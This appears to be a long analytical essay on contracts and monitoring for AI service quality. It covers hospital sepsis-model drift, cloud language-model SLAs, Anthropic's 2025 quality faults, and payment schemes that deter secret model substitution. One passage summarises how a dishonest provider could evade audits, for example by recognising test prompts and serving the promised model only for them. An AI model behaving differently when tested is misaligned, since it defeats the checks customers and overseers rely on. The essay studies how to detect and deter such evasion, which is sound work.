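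Naveed and colleagues report that many monitoring tools track changes in a model's inputs because labels are scarce. Input changes are a weak substitute for labels. Kolla and colleagues found large changes in 19 of the inputs to the veterans' score, but when they rebuilt the model without the inputs they suspected, its accuracy declined just as much.

Treatment can also make a correct alert look like a false alarm, because a patient treated in time may never develop the illness. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 patients, 50 will become seriously ill without early treatment. The model sends 100 alerts, including alerts for 30 of those 50 patients, and prompt treatment prevents the illness in 15 of the 30.

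| | If nobody acts on the alerts | If doctors act on them |
|---|---|---|
| Ill patients with an alert | 30 | 15 |
| Ill patients without an alert | 20 | 20 |
| Alerts that look right | 30% | 15% |
| Cases that the model seems to catch | 60% | 43% |

The model is equally good in both columns, but the supplier would do worse under a contract that scored the model from hospital records, because the alerts had worked. *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* (Ansari, Baur and Admon, 2026) reports errors of this size in simulations. When alerts raised the chance of treatment by 16 percentage points, the measured share of correct alerts was about 65% below the true share in relative terms.

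The hospital could hide the alerts for a random group of patients and measure accuracy on them. Ansari and colleagues point out that this becomes hard to justify once staff rely on the software. They propose estimating how much illness the treatment prevented and correcting the scores for it. The correction worked well in their simulations. In a real hospital, it depends on knowing how well the treatment works and on accounting for every important difference between treated and untreated patients, and the supplier and the hospital could argue about both for a long time.

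If the software affects care only through its alerts, this problem doesn't change the rate of illness among patients without an alert, which stays at 20 in 900 in this example. A contract could track that rate, but it would also change with the disease rate.

Alerts can also make the measured accuracy too high. An alert may prompt a doctor to order cultures and antibiotics, and because those orders are part of the definition of sepsis that Wong, Currey and colleagues used, they can help a patient count as a correct prediction. They think the effect was small in their study, because staff were already getting alerts from the old version and sepsis rates didn't change after the new one went live. This is fairly reassuring, though it doesn't rule out some inflation.

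### How many patients it takes

Even with perfect labels, a hospital needs enough cases to tell a real decline from bad luck. Suppose a supplier guarantees that its software will catch 90% of sepsis cases, and the true rate falls to 85%. The hospital wants at most a 5% chance of accusing the supplier wrongly if the rate is still 90%, and an 80% chance of detecting the fall if it has happened. Statisticians call this a one-sided 5% test with 80% power. If p₀ is the promised rate and p₁ the lower one, the number of cases needed is approximately

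n = [(1.645 × √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.842 × √(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₀ − p₁)]²

The values 1.645 and 0.842 are the normal distribution values for the 5% and the 80%. With 0.90 and 0.85, the top of the fraction is 0.794 and the bottom is 0.05, so n is about 250.

If 5% of patients have sepsis, a hospital needs about 5,000 admissions to see 250 patients with it. The table shows how long that would take a hospital with 2,000 admissions a year.

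| True rate falls from 90% to | Sepsis cases needed | Admissions needed | Time at 2,000 admissions a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 33 | 660 | 4 months |
| 80% | 69 | 1,400 | 8 months |
| 85% | 250 | 5,000 | 2½ years |
| 88% | 1,470 | 29,400 | 15 years |

If the contract allows only one year to bring a claim, as US sales law permits, this hospital would have about 100 cases by the deadline. With that many cases, it would have less than a 50% chance of detecting a fall to 85%.

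Small hospitals need much longer than large ones to collect 250 sepsis cases. The Michigan hospital had 2,552 cases in ten and a half months, so it would collect 250 in about a month. The Massachusetts system includes two critical access hospitals, a US category for small, mostly rural hospitals. Together they had 102 cases in five and a half months under the broadest definition of sepsis, and 19 under the narrowest. At those rates, each would need over two years to reach 250 cases under the broadest definition and about 12 years under the narrowest.

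Testing more often doesn't solve this. The hospital with 2,000 admissions sees about eight sepsis cases a month. If it ran a separate test at the 5% significance level every month, it would have up to a 46% chance of accusing a blameless supplier at least once in a year.

Small hospitals could pool their cases, and twenty hospitals would have enough in about six weeks. Pooling works well if they all share one model, but less well for Epic's second version, because each health system can train its own and a good average could hide one bad model. The contract could also start the claim period when the hospital has labelled its 250th case rather than on delivery. Suppliers would presumably resist such an open-ended promise, and an insurer covering the same risk would have to wait just as long for evidence.

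### Which hospitals check

Many hospitals don't measure accuracy at all. *Moving beyond the benchmarks* cites a survey in which 61% of 2,425 US hospitals using predictive models checked accuracy on their own patients, and 44% checked for bias. Rural and critical access hospitals, which have the fewest cases to check with, were less likely to check than hospitals with more resources.

*A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration* reports that in 2024, 58.1% of US hospitals in a national sample did some monitoring of AI tools after launch, and that most of those did not check for drift continuously.

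These percentages probably overstate how well hospitals check their sepsis alerts. In the national survey behind *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals*, a hospital counts as doing a check if it reports doing it for most or all of its predictive AI. A hospital could qualify without checking its sepsis alert, or after looking at far fewer than 250 cases.

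There is much less evidence on what hospitals ask of suppliers after launch. Hospital executives are discussing the question, which Dyrda (2026) put to medical information chiefs at two US health systems in *'AI is a living organism'*. Vaidya (2026) reports in *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI* that the American Medical Association, which represents doctors, wants developers, hospitals and doctors each to carry distinct responsibilities for clinical AI. The association set this out in a position paper, which does not bind suppliers.

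Official advice in Norway is more concrete but leaves out accuracy. *Agreements* (2025), from the health directorate (Helsedirektoratet), tells hospitals to use a service-level agreement that sets response times for errors and includes a plan for version updates. A supplier could meet both terms while its alerts became steadily less accurate, especially if nobody at the hospital measured their accuracy and so nobody reported an error.

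### Planned changes and the FDA

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates some clinical software as medical devices. A supplier normally needs a new authorization to make a significant change to such a device. Since 2022, however, federal law has let the FDA approve a "predetermined change control plan". In its final guidance for AI devices, dated December 2024, the FDA asks the supplier to describe its planned changes, how it will develop and test each one, and what risks they carry. Once the FDA approves the plan, the supplier can make those changes without applying again.

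Such a plan would help with a model that needs regular retraining. But it covers changes the supplier makes to the software, and the veterans' score lost accuracy even though its formula stayed the same. Kolla and colleagues note that the FDA has also called for monitoring to track drift and its causes. In September 2025 the agency requested public comments, without creating any new duty, on how to measure the performance of AI devices in real use, including how to detect drift and what should trigger a response.

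*AEGIS*, a research proposal for managing medical AI under US and EU rules, combines the two tasks. In its sepsis example, each new version of a model must pass a test on a fixed set of 4,067 patients. The system rejects a version that catches less than 65% of sepsis cases and sends one that catches at least 65% but less than 66% to clinicians for review. A separate drift score compares incoming data with earlier data and raises an alarm above 0.90.

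The hospital can use the fixed set to detect that an update has made the model worse, but not that its patients have changed. The drift score can detect a change in patients, but the hospital still has to label recent cases to find out whether the alerts have become less accurate.

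## Language-model services: guaranteed uptime, unguaranteed quality

A hospital normally knows which version of its sepsis model it is running, because someone had to install it. A hosted language model runs on the provider's computers, and the provider can change how the system produces answers on any day. In the standard contracts for these services, providers guarantee that an answer will arrive, and sometimes how fast, but not that it will be right.

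### What the main providers promise

Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell access to language models through their cloud services. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Service Level Agreement* (2023) covers Bedrock, which offers models from several developers. Google Cloud's *Gemini Online Inference API on Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform Service Level Agreement*, last changed on 30 June 2026, covers Google's Gemini models. Microsoft hosts OpenAI's models under terms described in *The Azure OpenAI SLA and support plans*, a guide from Redress Compliance, a consultancy that negotiates for buyers. Microsoft's speed promises depend on how the customer pays, and it makes none for standard deployments.

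OpenAI and Anthropic also sell directly to customers. Redress Compliance's *The SLA Gap in Enterprise AI Contracts* describes the two companies' standard terms as offering no uptime guarantee, service credits or performance commitment. OpenAI's *Fast mode for API Customers* lists 99.9% uptime for a more expensive tier, but OpenAI limits that promise to enterprise customers.

| Provider | Monthly uptime | Speed, in tokens per second | Credit on the month's bill | Accuracy of outputs |
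|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWS (Bedrock) | 99.9% | None | 10%, 25% or 100% | Not measured |
| Google Cloud (Gemini) | 99.5%, or 95% for some models | 60 to 110, for three older models on reserved capacity | 10%, 25% or 50% | Not measured |
| Microsoft (Azure OpenAI) | 99.9% | A target for each model, on priority or reserved capacity | 10% or 25% | Not covered |
| OpenAI (direct, Fast mode) | 99.9% | 50 to 100 for GPT-5.6 and earlier, none for newer models | Depends on the contract | The customer's responsibility |
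| Anthropic (direct, standard terms) | None | None | None | No commitment |

Newer models tend to have weaker guarantees. OpenAI's speed targets don't cover models newer than GPT-5.6, and Google's cover only the Gemini 2.5 family. In May 2026, Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform Online Inference Service Level Agreement (SLA)* promised 99.5% uptime without exception. By the end of June, Google had added a 95% level for some models, which allows 36 hours of downtime in a 30-day month instead of 3.6.

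OpenAI's May 2025 services agreement makes the customer solely responsible for "evaluating the accuracy and appropriateness of Output for Customer's use case". OpenAI also disclaims any guarantee that outputs will be accurate or that it will correct defects. ConductAtlas (2026), a service that tracks changes in companies' terms, reports that a newer version took effect in January 2026, and it still lists the disclaimer. OpenAI's agreement for US federal customers has the same clause on evaluating accuracy.

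OpenAI does give one warranty, that its services will match their documentation in all material respects. This warranty would help a customer if a documented feature stopped working, but probably not if answers got worse, unless the documentation gave a figure for accuracy. If a claim succeeds, damages are normally capped at the fees the customer paid over the previous 12 months.

### One month's uptime

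Suppose the company with the invoice system runs it through Bedrock, pays $20,000 in a 30-day month, and sends requests around the clock. AWS divides the month into 8,640 five-minute intervals. For each interval it calculates the share of requests that did not return a 500 error, the standard code for a server failure, and then it averages the shares. If Bedrock returns nothing but errors for two hours, 24 intervals score 0% and the others score 100%:

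Uptime = (8,640 − 24) / 8,640 = 99.72%

That is below 99.9%, so the company can claim a 10% credit, or $2,000.

Suppose that Bedrock answers every request the following month, but the model puts every invoice in the wrong category. No request returns an error, so uptime is 100% and AWS owes nothing. AWS could have owed the company compensation if Bedrock had been down, but it excludes failures from underlying software that causes "repeated model crashes or an inoperable model".

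The formulas also treat partial failures differently. Google counts downtime only when more than 5% of requests fail for at least five minutes in a row. If 4% of requests failed all month, Google would record 100% uptime, while AWS would record 96% and owe a 25% credit. But AWS counts any interval without requests as fully available, which hurts customers who work in batches. If a company sends all its invoices in one hour each working day and Bedrock is down for that hour on three days out of 22, 14% of its batches fail, but AWS records 99.6% uptime and owes a 10% credit.

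None of these providers issues credits automatically. AWS and Google require the customer to submit a claim with logs of the failures, and Google requires the claim within 30 days.

The speed guarantees are limited too. Google's target applies to the median response in each five-minute period, so half the responses can be slower. Google starts timing at the first token of the visible answer, after the model has finished thinking, and counts only responses of more than 75 tokens. Responses from an invoice system that returns a two- or three-word category would not count.

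If a customer's traffic grows quickly while OpenAI's Fast mode is running slowly, OpenAI may move some requests to standard processing and charge the standard price for them. OpenAI's *Fast mode FAQ* adds that eligible enterprise agreements "may" provide credits for missed speed targets. When a customer asked in the forum thread *OpenAI "Priority" Tier SLA* how to measure the promised speed, an employee replied that OpenAI was working on a dashboard for customers whose contracts include the promise.

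Redress Compliance reviewed between 12 and 18 Azure OpenAI deals in 2024 and 2025, and says that in every incident that did measurable damage, the service had slowed down but was still answering. The sample is small, and the firm sells negotiating help. The review may also undercount wrong answers, because they can look like correct ones and are harder to notice than slowness.

### Claude's answers in August and September 2025

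Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes in unusual detail how three faults in the systems that run Claude lowered the service's quality while it stayed up.

| Fault | Models affected | Dates in 2025 | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests sent to the wrong servers | Sonnet 4 | 5 August to 4 September | Worse answers |
| Wrong settings on some servers | Opus 4 and 4.1; Sonnet 4 | 25 to 28 August; 25 August to 2 September | Thai or Chinese characters in English answers, and errors in code |
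| A bug in the compiler, which translates code for the chips | Haiku 3.5; probably Opus 3 and perhaps Sonnet 4 | Late August to 4 September, or 12 September for Opus 3 | The likeliest next word sometimes dropped |

The routing fault affected the most requests over the longest time. It sent some ordinary requests to servers that Anthropic was preparing for very long inputs. At first, it misrouted 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic spread traffic across its servers made misrouting much more common, and the share reached 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August. About 30% of the people using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message go to the wrong type of server. Some users were affected more than others, because once a wrong server had handled a request, it was likely to get the follow-ups as well.

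The compiler bug was harder to find. A language model calculates a probability for every possible next token and then picks one of the likelier ones. To save time, Anthropic used an approximate method to find the likeliest tokens, which was supposed to make mistakes only among the unlikely ones. On Google's TPU chips it sometimes returned completely wrong results. A workaround that Anthropic had added in December 2024 for a related problem happened to hide the bug, and in August its engineers removed the workaround, thinking they had fixed the cause. The bug then appeared or disappeared depending on unrelated conditions, such as how many requests a chip was handling together, so the same prompt could work once and fail the next time.

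Anthropic runs benchmarks and spot checks and tries changes on a small group first, but these checks missed the problems users were reporting. It says this was partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, and partly because the company's privacy rules limit when engineers can read users' conversations, which made the bad answers harder to examine. Each fault also produced different symptoms on different platforms, so the complaints looked random.

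Better tests might also have missed the early phase. Suppose every misrouted request got a wrong answer, which is surely too pessimistic. With 0.8% of requests misrouted, a system that is normally right 90% of the time would fall to 89.3%. By the formula used for the sepsis alerts, a test would need about 11,000 cases to detect that drop reliably. With 16% misrouted, accuracy would fall to 75.6%, and about 35 cases would be enough, but only if someone ran the test during that hour. Anthropic has since said that it will run quality tests continuously on its production systems, which should catch a fault as large as the 16% one.

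Customers got little warning. Users began complaining in early August, and Anthropic began investigating late that month. On 9 September Willison noted a status notice that listed two faults as resolved, and pointed out that an earlier one had affected Opus 4 and 4.1 for 56.5 hours. According to Anthropic's public log of the incident, *Model output quality* (2025), the company added Opus 3 to the list of affected models on 12 September and closed the incident on 17 September.

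Anthropic also states that it never lowers quality because of demand, time of day or server load. Customers can't check that from outside, but there is little reason to doubt Anthropic's explanation of these faults, which is detailed, embarrassing to the company and consistent with what customers saw.

None of the standard terms described above would have compensated a customer. The routing fault reached Bedrock, where it peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests. Those requests still returned answers, so they counted as successes. If they had returned server errors instead, an account with that error rate all month would have had 99.82% uptime and could have claimed a 10% credit.

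A duty to give notice would not have helped much either. OpenAI's agreement requires the company to tell customers about an update that materially reduces what the service can do, and lets them leave. But Anthropic did not know for weeks that its changes had done any harm, so it could not have told customers during that time.

An accuracy guarantee like the one in the longer invoice clause would have come closer to covering the loss of quality. Even so, a sample of 500 invoices from August would not have shown the average customer's loss of accuracy, though it might have shown the loss for a customer whose requests kept going back to the wrong servers.

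### What a version name fixes

A provider can change a hosted model without changing its name, most simply by putting a newer version behind that name. On OpenAI's Fast mode price list, the "GPT-4o" entry covers the versions from August and November 2024, while the May 2024 version has its own line and costs more. Providers can also compress the model, run it at a different numerical precision, or alter the instructions, filters and tools around it.

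Version pinning deals with the first of these. OpenAI's *Scale Tier for API Customers* sells capacity on "one specific model snapshot" for at least 30 days at a time. OpenAI's *Reserved Tier for API Customers* replaces it from GPT-5.6 on, but refers only to "a specific model", so a buyer should ask whether that still means a fixed version. Pinning does nothing about the rest. For example, in August 2025 customers who asked for Sonnet 4 got that model, but on the wrong servers.

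Customers can't check which version of a model they are using by asking it. Microsoft tells them to expect wrong answers, because a model just predicts the next piece of text and can't look up what is running. Microsoft instead refers them to the name on their deployment page, which is Microsoft's own record.

Pinned versions also expire. The technology blogger Zava (2026) gives a recent example in *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window*. On 30 September 2026, Anthropic told developers that it would retire the version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 dated 29 September 2025 on 30 November, and recommended Sonnet 5.5 as the replacement. Developers got 61 days' notice, compared with the 90 days in the template by Bridge and colleagues. A customer that built its invoice system on Sonnet 4.5 in June 2026 could use it for about five months before having to switch.

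Zava's main point is that a customer can know the shutdown date without knowing whether the replacement works. To find out, the customer needs access to the new model while the old one is still running, and its own cases to try on both. This is why a 2026 US federal clause adds an evaluation period for successor models. OpenAI had scheduled its own evaluation tool, Evals, to shut down on the same date, 30 November, so a customer that used it to compare models had to replace the model and the tool at once.

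A replacement model can also cost more. Redress Compliance calculates that processing 150,000 input tokens a minute at Microsoft takes 35 units of reserved capacity on GPT-5 and 125 on GPT-5.5. A company that sells invoice software built on someone else's model can't promise its customers a pinned version for longer than the model's developer keeps it running.

### Testing from outside

The best-known early attempt to detect changes in a hosted model was Chen, Zaharia and Zou's *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023). They asked the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 whether numbers were prime, and accuracy fell from 97.6% to 2.4%. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor pointed out that every number in the test was prime. The March version tended to answer "prime" whatever the number, and the June version "not prime", so the test mostly measured a change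 in the model's default answer. An invoice test in which nearly every item belongs to one category has the same flaw. Chen and colleagues later added composite numbers and reported a smaller fall, from 84% to 51%.

In the coding test, the share of answers that ran as code without editing fell from 52% to 10%, largely because the newer version wrapped its code in formatting marks. The code itself may have been no worse, but the change would have broken the product of a customer whose software required bare code.

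Later work compared whole distributions of text instead of marking answers right or wrong. In *Model Equality Testing* (2024), Gao, Liang and Guestrin send the same prompts many times to a commercial service and to a reference copy of the model that they run themselves, then measure how similar the answers are, position by position. If both are the same model, two answers from different sources should be about as similar as two from the same source. With an average of ten answers per prompt, the test detected a typical alteration, such as compression, about 77% of the time. In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues applied it to 31 services offering Meta's Llama models, and 11 gave answers that didn't match those from the weights Meta had released.

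This doesn't show that those 11 services were worse or that anyone meant to cheat, because a harmless difference in settings can also change the text. The method also needs a reference copy, which exists for Llama because Meta publishes the weights. Nobody outside Anthropic or OpenAI can run a reference copy of Claude or GPT-6, so customers can only compare today's answers with answers they saved earlier. That comparison would never reveal a substitution that was there from the start.

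*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025), by Cai, Shi and colleagues, examines how a dishonest provider could evade such tests. The provider could compress the model only slightly, send a fraction of requests to a cheaper one, or recognize the test prompts and use the promised model for those. Cai and colleagues found that methods relying on text alone do badly against subtle substitution. Comparing the probabilities the model assigns to each token works better, but many providers don't reveal them. The paper also discusses secure hardware that can certify which model is running. Such hardware would show fairly directly whether a provider had substituted a model, but it would not have found Anthropic's compiler bug, since the right model was running. Another approach is to set payment so that substitution is unprofitable even when nobody detects it.

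### The case against promising accuracy

Suppliers' usual objection, that the customer may provide poor data, applies to hosted models too, and here the customer also writes the instructions. The provider doesn't know the correct answers for the customer's cases and may have promised not to look at the customer's data. Anthropic's trouble in tracing its own faults suggests that such privacy promises make problems harder to diagnose. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) also makes users responsible for the actions its agents take on their behalf.

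Poor data and vague instructions are a good reason not to promise 90% accuracy on any customer's invoices, but a much weaker reason not to promise that the service won't get worse. If the customer saves a set of invoices and reruns it each month with exactly the same instructions, any large fall in the score comes from the provider's side. By the same formula as before, detecting a fall from 90% to 88% takes about 1,470 invoices, which would take around 74 hours to label, but only once. The customer would still carry the risk that its invoices change, which seems fair. None of the standard terms above includes a promise that the service won't get worse.

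*AgentSLA* (Jouneaux and Cabot, 2025) presents a formal language for writing service-level agreements about AI agents, with a program that checks whether an agreement follows the language's rules. Each guarantee names the agent it covers, any conditions that must hold first, and a target that compares a metric with a number. In the paper's worked example, the average wait for the first token over the last ten messages must be under one second.

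The preconditions could address part of the providers' objection. For example, the parties could limit an accuracy target to invoices scanned above a certain resolution. Each metric also has an uncertainty figure, because an agent may answer the same question differently each time.

Jouneaux and Cabot add a metric for drift, which subtracts the average over one period from the average over the next. That would suit a promise that the service won't get worse, but it misses slow decline. Suppose the agreement allows accuracy to drop by at most two percentage points from one month to the next. A system that starts at 93% and loses one point a month passes every time, even though its accuracy falls to 84% after nine months. The parties can prevent this by combining the drift target with a fixed minimum, which the language allows.

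Jouneaux and Cabot acknowledge that some of the qualities they list, such as creativity, have no precise metric yet. Measuring accuracy under AgentSLA still requires someone to supply the correct answers. The language's grammar also has no element for a remedy, so a provider could miss every target in a valid agreement and owe nothing unless the parties specified a remedy elsewhere.

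## Payment rules for hidden quality: the anytime contract

Outside tests can miss a provider that secretly sends some requests to a cheaper model. A customer can also choose a payment rule that makes using the cheaper model less profitable. Economists call this problem moral hazard, the incentive to supply less quality than promised when the buyer cannot see what is supplied. Their usual remedy is a contract, which *An Introduction to Contract Theory for Computer Scientists* (2026) defines narrowly as a payment scheme that depends on performance.

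*Anytime Contracts for AI Services* (Velasevic, Saig and Mazumdar, 2026) presents such a payment scheme for customers who can leave at any time. It builds on earlier schemes for a fixed number of tasks.

### When the number of tasks is fixed

Saig, Einav and Talgam-Cohen (2024), in *Incentivizing Quality Text Generation via Statistical Contracts*, describe a healthcare company that pays by the token for summaries of medical notes and wants the best model to write them. The provider could send some of the notes to a cheaper model at the same price per token, and the company would attribute the bad summaries to chance. They propose that the customer score each answer automatically and pay according to the score.

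In the earlier inspection example, switching to the cheaper model saved the supplier $10,000 a month and lowered its chance of passing a 200-invoice test by about 65 percentage points. A bonus for passing therefore deters the switch if it is at least $10,000 / 0.65, or about $15,400.

Statisticians call the largest such gap the total variation distance. It is the largest difference between the two models in the probability of any event, so it measures how easily we can tell the models apart from their results. *Delegated Classification* (Saig, Talgam-Cohen and Rosenfeld, 2023) proves that in a two-model case like this one, the smallest possible maximum payment is the extra cost of the better model divided by this distance.

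In experiments with Meta's Llama models, Saig and colleagues found that the payment depended on the gap between the models' success rates, not on how hard the tasks were. The easier of two programming tests required the higher payment because the models' scores on it were closer together. When the customer knew only an upper limit on the provider's costs, the payment rose by about 15%.

In *Contracting for LLM Delegation* (Sreenivas and Larson, 2026), the provider instead receives a fixed share of the value of its output. The provider secretly chooses the model and how many tokens to use, and it switches to the better model once its share passes a threshold. For a task that either succeeds or fails, a share of the value is a payment per success.

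### Two rules that fail when the customer can leave

Velasevic and colleagues take their main example from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which tests AI agents on repairing software. Claude Opus 4.1 solved 61% of the tasks at a cost of $27.03 each, and the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 50% at $8.05. Suppose a provider promises Opus but can secretly use Sonnet, which saves $18.98 a task. (The paper doesn't accuse Anthropic of doing this.)

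If the customer brings a fixed number of tasks, paying per success works. Opus costs $18.98 more per task and succeeds 11 percentage points more often, so a price of about $173 per success (18.98 / 0.11) covers its extra cost.

Suppose the customer has one problem, keeps trying until the provider solves it, and then leaves. The provider gets paid for exactly one success, whichever model it uses.

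| | Opus 4.1 | 3.7 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| Expected attempts | 1.64 | 2 |
| Expected cost | $44.31 | $16.10 |
| Payment | $173 | $173 |
| Expected profit | $128.69 | $156.90 |

Sonnet is $28.21 more profitable, and raising the price doesn't change that difference because it adds the same amount to both columns. The rule fails for this customer whenever the ratio of the costs (here 3.36) is larger than the ratio of the success rates (1.22).

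Another rule is to pay only if every task succeeds. For a fixed number of tasks, it has the lowest expected payment of any rule that deters the switch. With five tasks, the customer would promise about $1,780 for a perfect record. Opus achieves one 8% of the time, so the customer would pay about $150 on average, compared with $526 under a rule that pays $173 per success.

But a customer who leaves at the first failure pays nothing, because the record always ends with a failure. The provider loses $69 on average with Opus and $16 with Sonnet, so it uses Sonnet.

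The rule can still fail when the number of tasks is limited. Velasevic and colleagues give an example with at most two tasks, in which the customer leaves if the first task succeeds and tries once more if it fails. The provider earns twice as much with the cheap model as with the good one.

### Paying when the record favours the promised model

Their solution uses the likelihood ratio, which compares how well the two models explain the results so far:

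M = probability of these results with the cheaper model / probability of these results with the promised model

M starts at 1. Each success multiplies it by 0.50 / 0.61, or 0.82, and each failure multiplies it by 0.50 / 0.39, or 1.28. When the customer leaves, it pays a fixed sum B if M is 1 or less, and nothing otherwise. Here is how that would work over seven tasks:

| Task | Result | M | Payment if the customer leaves now |
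|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Success | 0.82 | B |
| 2 | Failure | 1.05 | Nothing |
| 3 | Success | 0.86 | B |
| 4 | Success | 0.71 | B |
| 5 | Failure | 0.91 | B |
| 6 | Failure | 1.16 | Nothing |
| 7 | Success | 0.95 | B |

For these two models, the customer pays if at least 55.5% of the tasks have succeeded, a threshold about halfway between the two success rates.

This rule is best because each dollar added to the payment for a particular record of results raises the provider's expected income with each model by the probability that the model produces that record. If M is above 1, the record is more likely with the cheaper model, so the added dollar rewards cheating and the customer should pay nothing. If M is below 1, the added dollar rewards honesty, so the customer should pay the maximum.

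A maximum payment of B then gives the promised model an advantage of B times the total variation distance between the two models' records. That advantage has to cover the promised model's extra cost. Since the provider doesn't know when the customer will leave, it has to do so for every exit rule the customer might follow. The theorem therefore sets

B = the largest value, over all exit rules, of (extra expected cost of the promised model) / (total variation distance between the records at exit)

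and proves that no rule with a smaller maximum payment works.

If the customer leaves after one task, B is $173. By the same formula, B is $311 if the customer may leave after one or two tasks, and $394 if the customer may stay for up to three. If the provider knew that the customer would stay for exactly three, $351 would be enough, so the freedom to leave raises B by 12% here.

The customer who forces the payment up to $394 leaves after two tasks if one succeeded and one failed, and otherwise stays for the third. One success and one failure give little evidence about which model the provider used. After two successes or two failures, a third result can't change whether the customer pays, so the third task only adds to the provider's costs.

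The number of exit rules grows extremely fast with the number of tasks. Velasevic and colleagues avoid listing them all by working backwards from the last possible task. At each point, they compare whether leaving or staying would make cheating more attractive. When each result is either a success or a failure, the calculation is quick even for hundreds of tasks.

### E-values and the freedom to stop

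The likelihood ratio is an e-value. *Hypothesis Testing with E-values* (Ramdas and Wang, 2024) defines an e-value as a statistic that is never negative and whose expected value is at most one if the hypothesis under test is true. Here the hypothesis is that the provider is using Opus. If it is, the next task multiplies M by 0.82 with probability 0.61 and by 1.28 with probability 0.39, which averages to 1.

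Ramdas and Wang explain e-values as bets. Someone who doubts the provider stakes a dollar, and M is the value of that stake after each task. If the provider is honest, the bet is fair, and no rule for when to stop makes it profitable on average. Ville's inequality also limits the chance that M ever reaches 20 to at most 5% when the provider is honest, however often the customer looks and whenever it stops.

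Ordinary significance tests don't have this property. Ramdas and Wang give the example of a coin that lands heads in seven of eight tosses, with the tail on the third. If the experimenter planned eight tosses, the p-value is 0.035, which many scientists would accept as evidence that the coin favours heads. If the plan was to stop after five heads in a row, the same tosses give a p-value of 0.078, which they usually wouldn't accept. The likelihood ratio is the same under both plans. A hospital that runs a separate test of its sepsis alerts every month has a similar problem.

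This guarantee does little for the contract with the lowest maximum payment, though. That contract's threshold is 1, where Ville's inequality only limits the chance to at most 100%. A provider that honestly uses Opus for exactly 25 tasks would go unpaid about 23% of the time. A customer who leaves as soon as M is above 1 would be able to leave without paying within two tasks 63% of the time.

The customer could protect the provider by using a higher threshold and a larger payment. Velasevic and colleagues treat the threshold as adjustable, but in this example the customer can barely raise it. M can't be higher than 1.28 after one task, so with a threshold of 1.28 or more, a customer who leaves after one task would pay whatever the result. The provider would then use Sonnet for that customer, however large the payment. As long as the customer may leave after a single task, an honest provider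 has to go unpaid if that task fails, which happens 39% of the time.

A better solution is to let the customer leave only at the end of a batch of work, such as a month of invoices. The theorem allows this because each step can contain any number of tasks. As with the inspections, a batch of 2,000 invoices would almost remove the risk that an honest supplier goes unpaid.

### Betting when the success rates are unknown

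To calculate M, the customer needs both success rates, and it rarely knows how often a secret substitute would succeed. The paper's second method needs only a promised service level, say 61%. An auditor starts with E = 1 and, before each task, chooses a stake λ on the result falling short of the promise. With s = 1 for a success and s = 0 for a failure, the update is

new E = old E × (1 + λ(0.61 − s))

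If λ is 0.3, a success multiplies E by 0.883 and a failure multiplies it by 1.183. When the customer leaves, it pays if E is at or below the threshold. If the provider delivers 61% or better on every task, the bet is fair or unfavourable to the auditor, so Ville's inequality applies to E as well. The method also works with graded scores, such as marks out of ten.

With λ = 0.46, the two factors become 0.82 and 1.28, and E is exactly the likelihood ratio. Choosing a stake therefore means guessing the substitute's success rate. A stake of 0.3 corresponds to a substitute that succeeds 54% of the time, and the customer then pays if at least about 57.5% of tasks succeed. A stake of 0.8 corresponds to a substitute that succeeds 42% of the time, and the payment threshold falls to about 51.5%.

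The auditor can decide whether the customer should pay without knowing anything about the substitute, but calculating how much to pay still requires both success rates and both costs, as Velasevic and colleagues acknowledge.

### Results on agent benchmark data

The first experiment used Opus and Sonnet, with limits of 25, 50, 100 and 200 tasks. It measured the markup, which is how much more the payment must be under an anytime contract than if the provider knew the exit date. The markup grew with the number of tasks and with the protection the contract gave an honest provider against going unpaid. A contract known to last exactly 25 tasks needs a payment of about $1,130, and an anytime contract with that limit needs at least as much. Running Opus on 25 tasks costs $676.

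The second experiment used the same two models and up to 25 tasks to measure how much a badly chosen stake adds to the payment. A stake of λ = 0.46 added nothing, and stakes close to it added only a little. This is encouraging, but the calculation used the models' measured success rates, which a real customer wouldn't have.

In the third experiment, the promised model was Claude Sonnet 4.5 on a high reasoning setting, which solved 72% of tasks at $9.28 each. The alternative was Claude 3.7 Sonnet on the same setting, which solved 54% at $7.78 each. Although the contract was designed to deter only that substitution, it also deterred switching to any other Claude model on the leaderboard.

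That test was easier than it sounds, because a provider has little reason to substitute some of the models. Opus 4.1, for example, costs nearly three times as much as Sonnet 4.5 and solves fewer tasks. A contract also doesn't automatically deter models that are worse and more expensive than the alternative it was designed against. A model that always fails can be the most profitable choice, because a customer who leaves at the first failure requests only one task.

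For this pair of models, the one-task payment is only 1.50 / 0.18, or $8.33, because the quality gap is wide and the saving is small. That is less than the $9.28 the task costs the provider. The theorem's payment makes the promised model the better choice of the two, but it doesn't make the job worth taking, so the customer would also have to pay a flat sum regardless of the results.

The benchmark data are also rough. According to the leaderboard's page *SWE-bench Verified Mini*, the benchmark has 50 tasks, and the 61% for Opus is the average of two runs, which scored 54% and 68%. With the costs unchanged, the one-task payment would be about $475 at 54% and $105 at 68%. The page's costs are what a customer would pay for access to the models, without discounts for reused text, so the provider's own costs are presumably lower.

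### Scores, substitutes and bargaining power

The contract depends on a quality score that both sides trust. On the leaderboard, software tests decide whether a repair works, but few business tasks can be checked so clearly. If an automatic grader gets 10% of results wrong at random, the gap between Opus and Sonnet shrinks from 11 points to 8.8, and the one-task payment rises from $173 to $216. Whoever grades the work also has a stake in the result. A customer could avoid the whole payment by marking a few good answers as failures.

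*Adaptive Contracts for Cost-Effective AI Delegation* (Saig, Garbuz and colleagues, 2026) studies how to reduce the cost of careful grading. The customer first runs a cheap check, such as the length of an answer, and pays for a detailed one only after certain results. This can save money, but in one of the paper's examples no contract leaves the customer with any gain, because the better model's work is worth $2 and costs $1, the cheap check reveals nothing, and the detailed check costs another $1.

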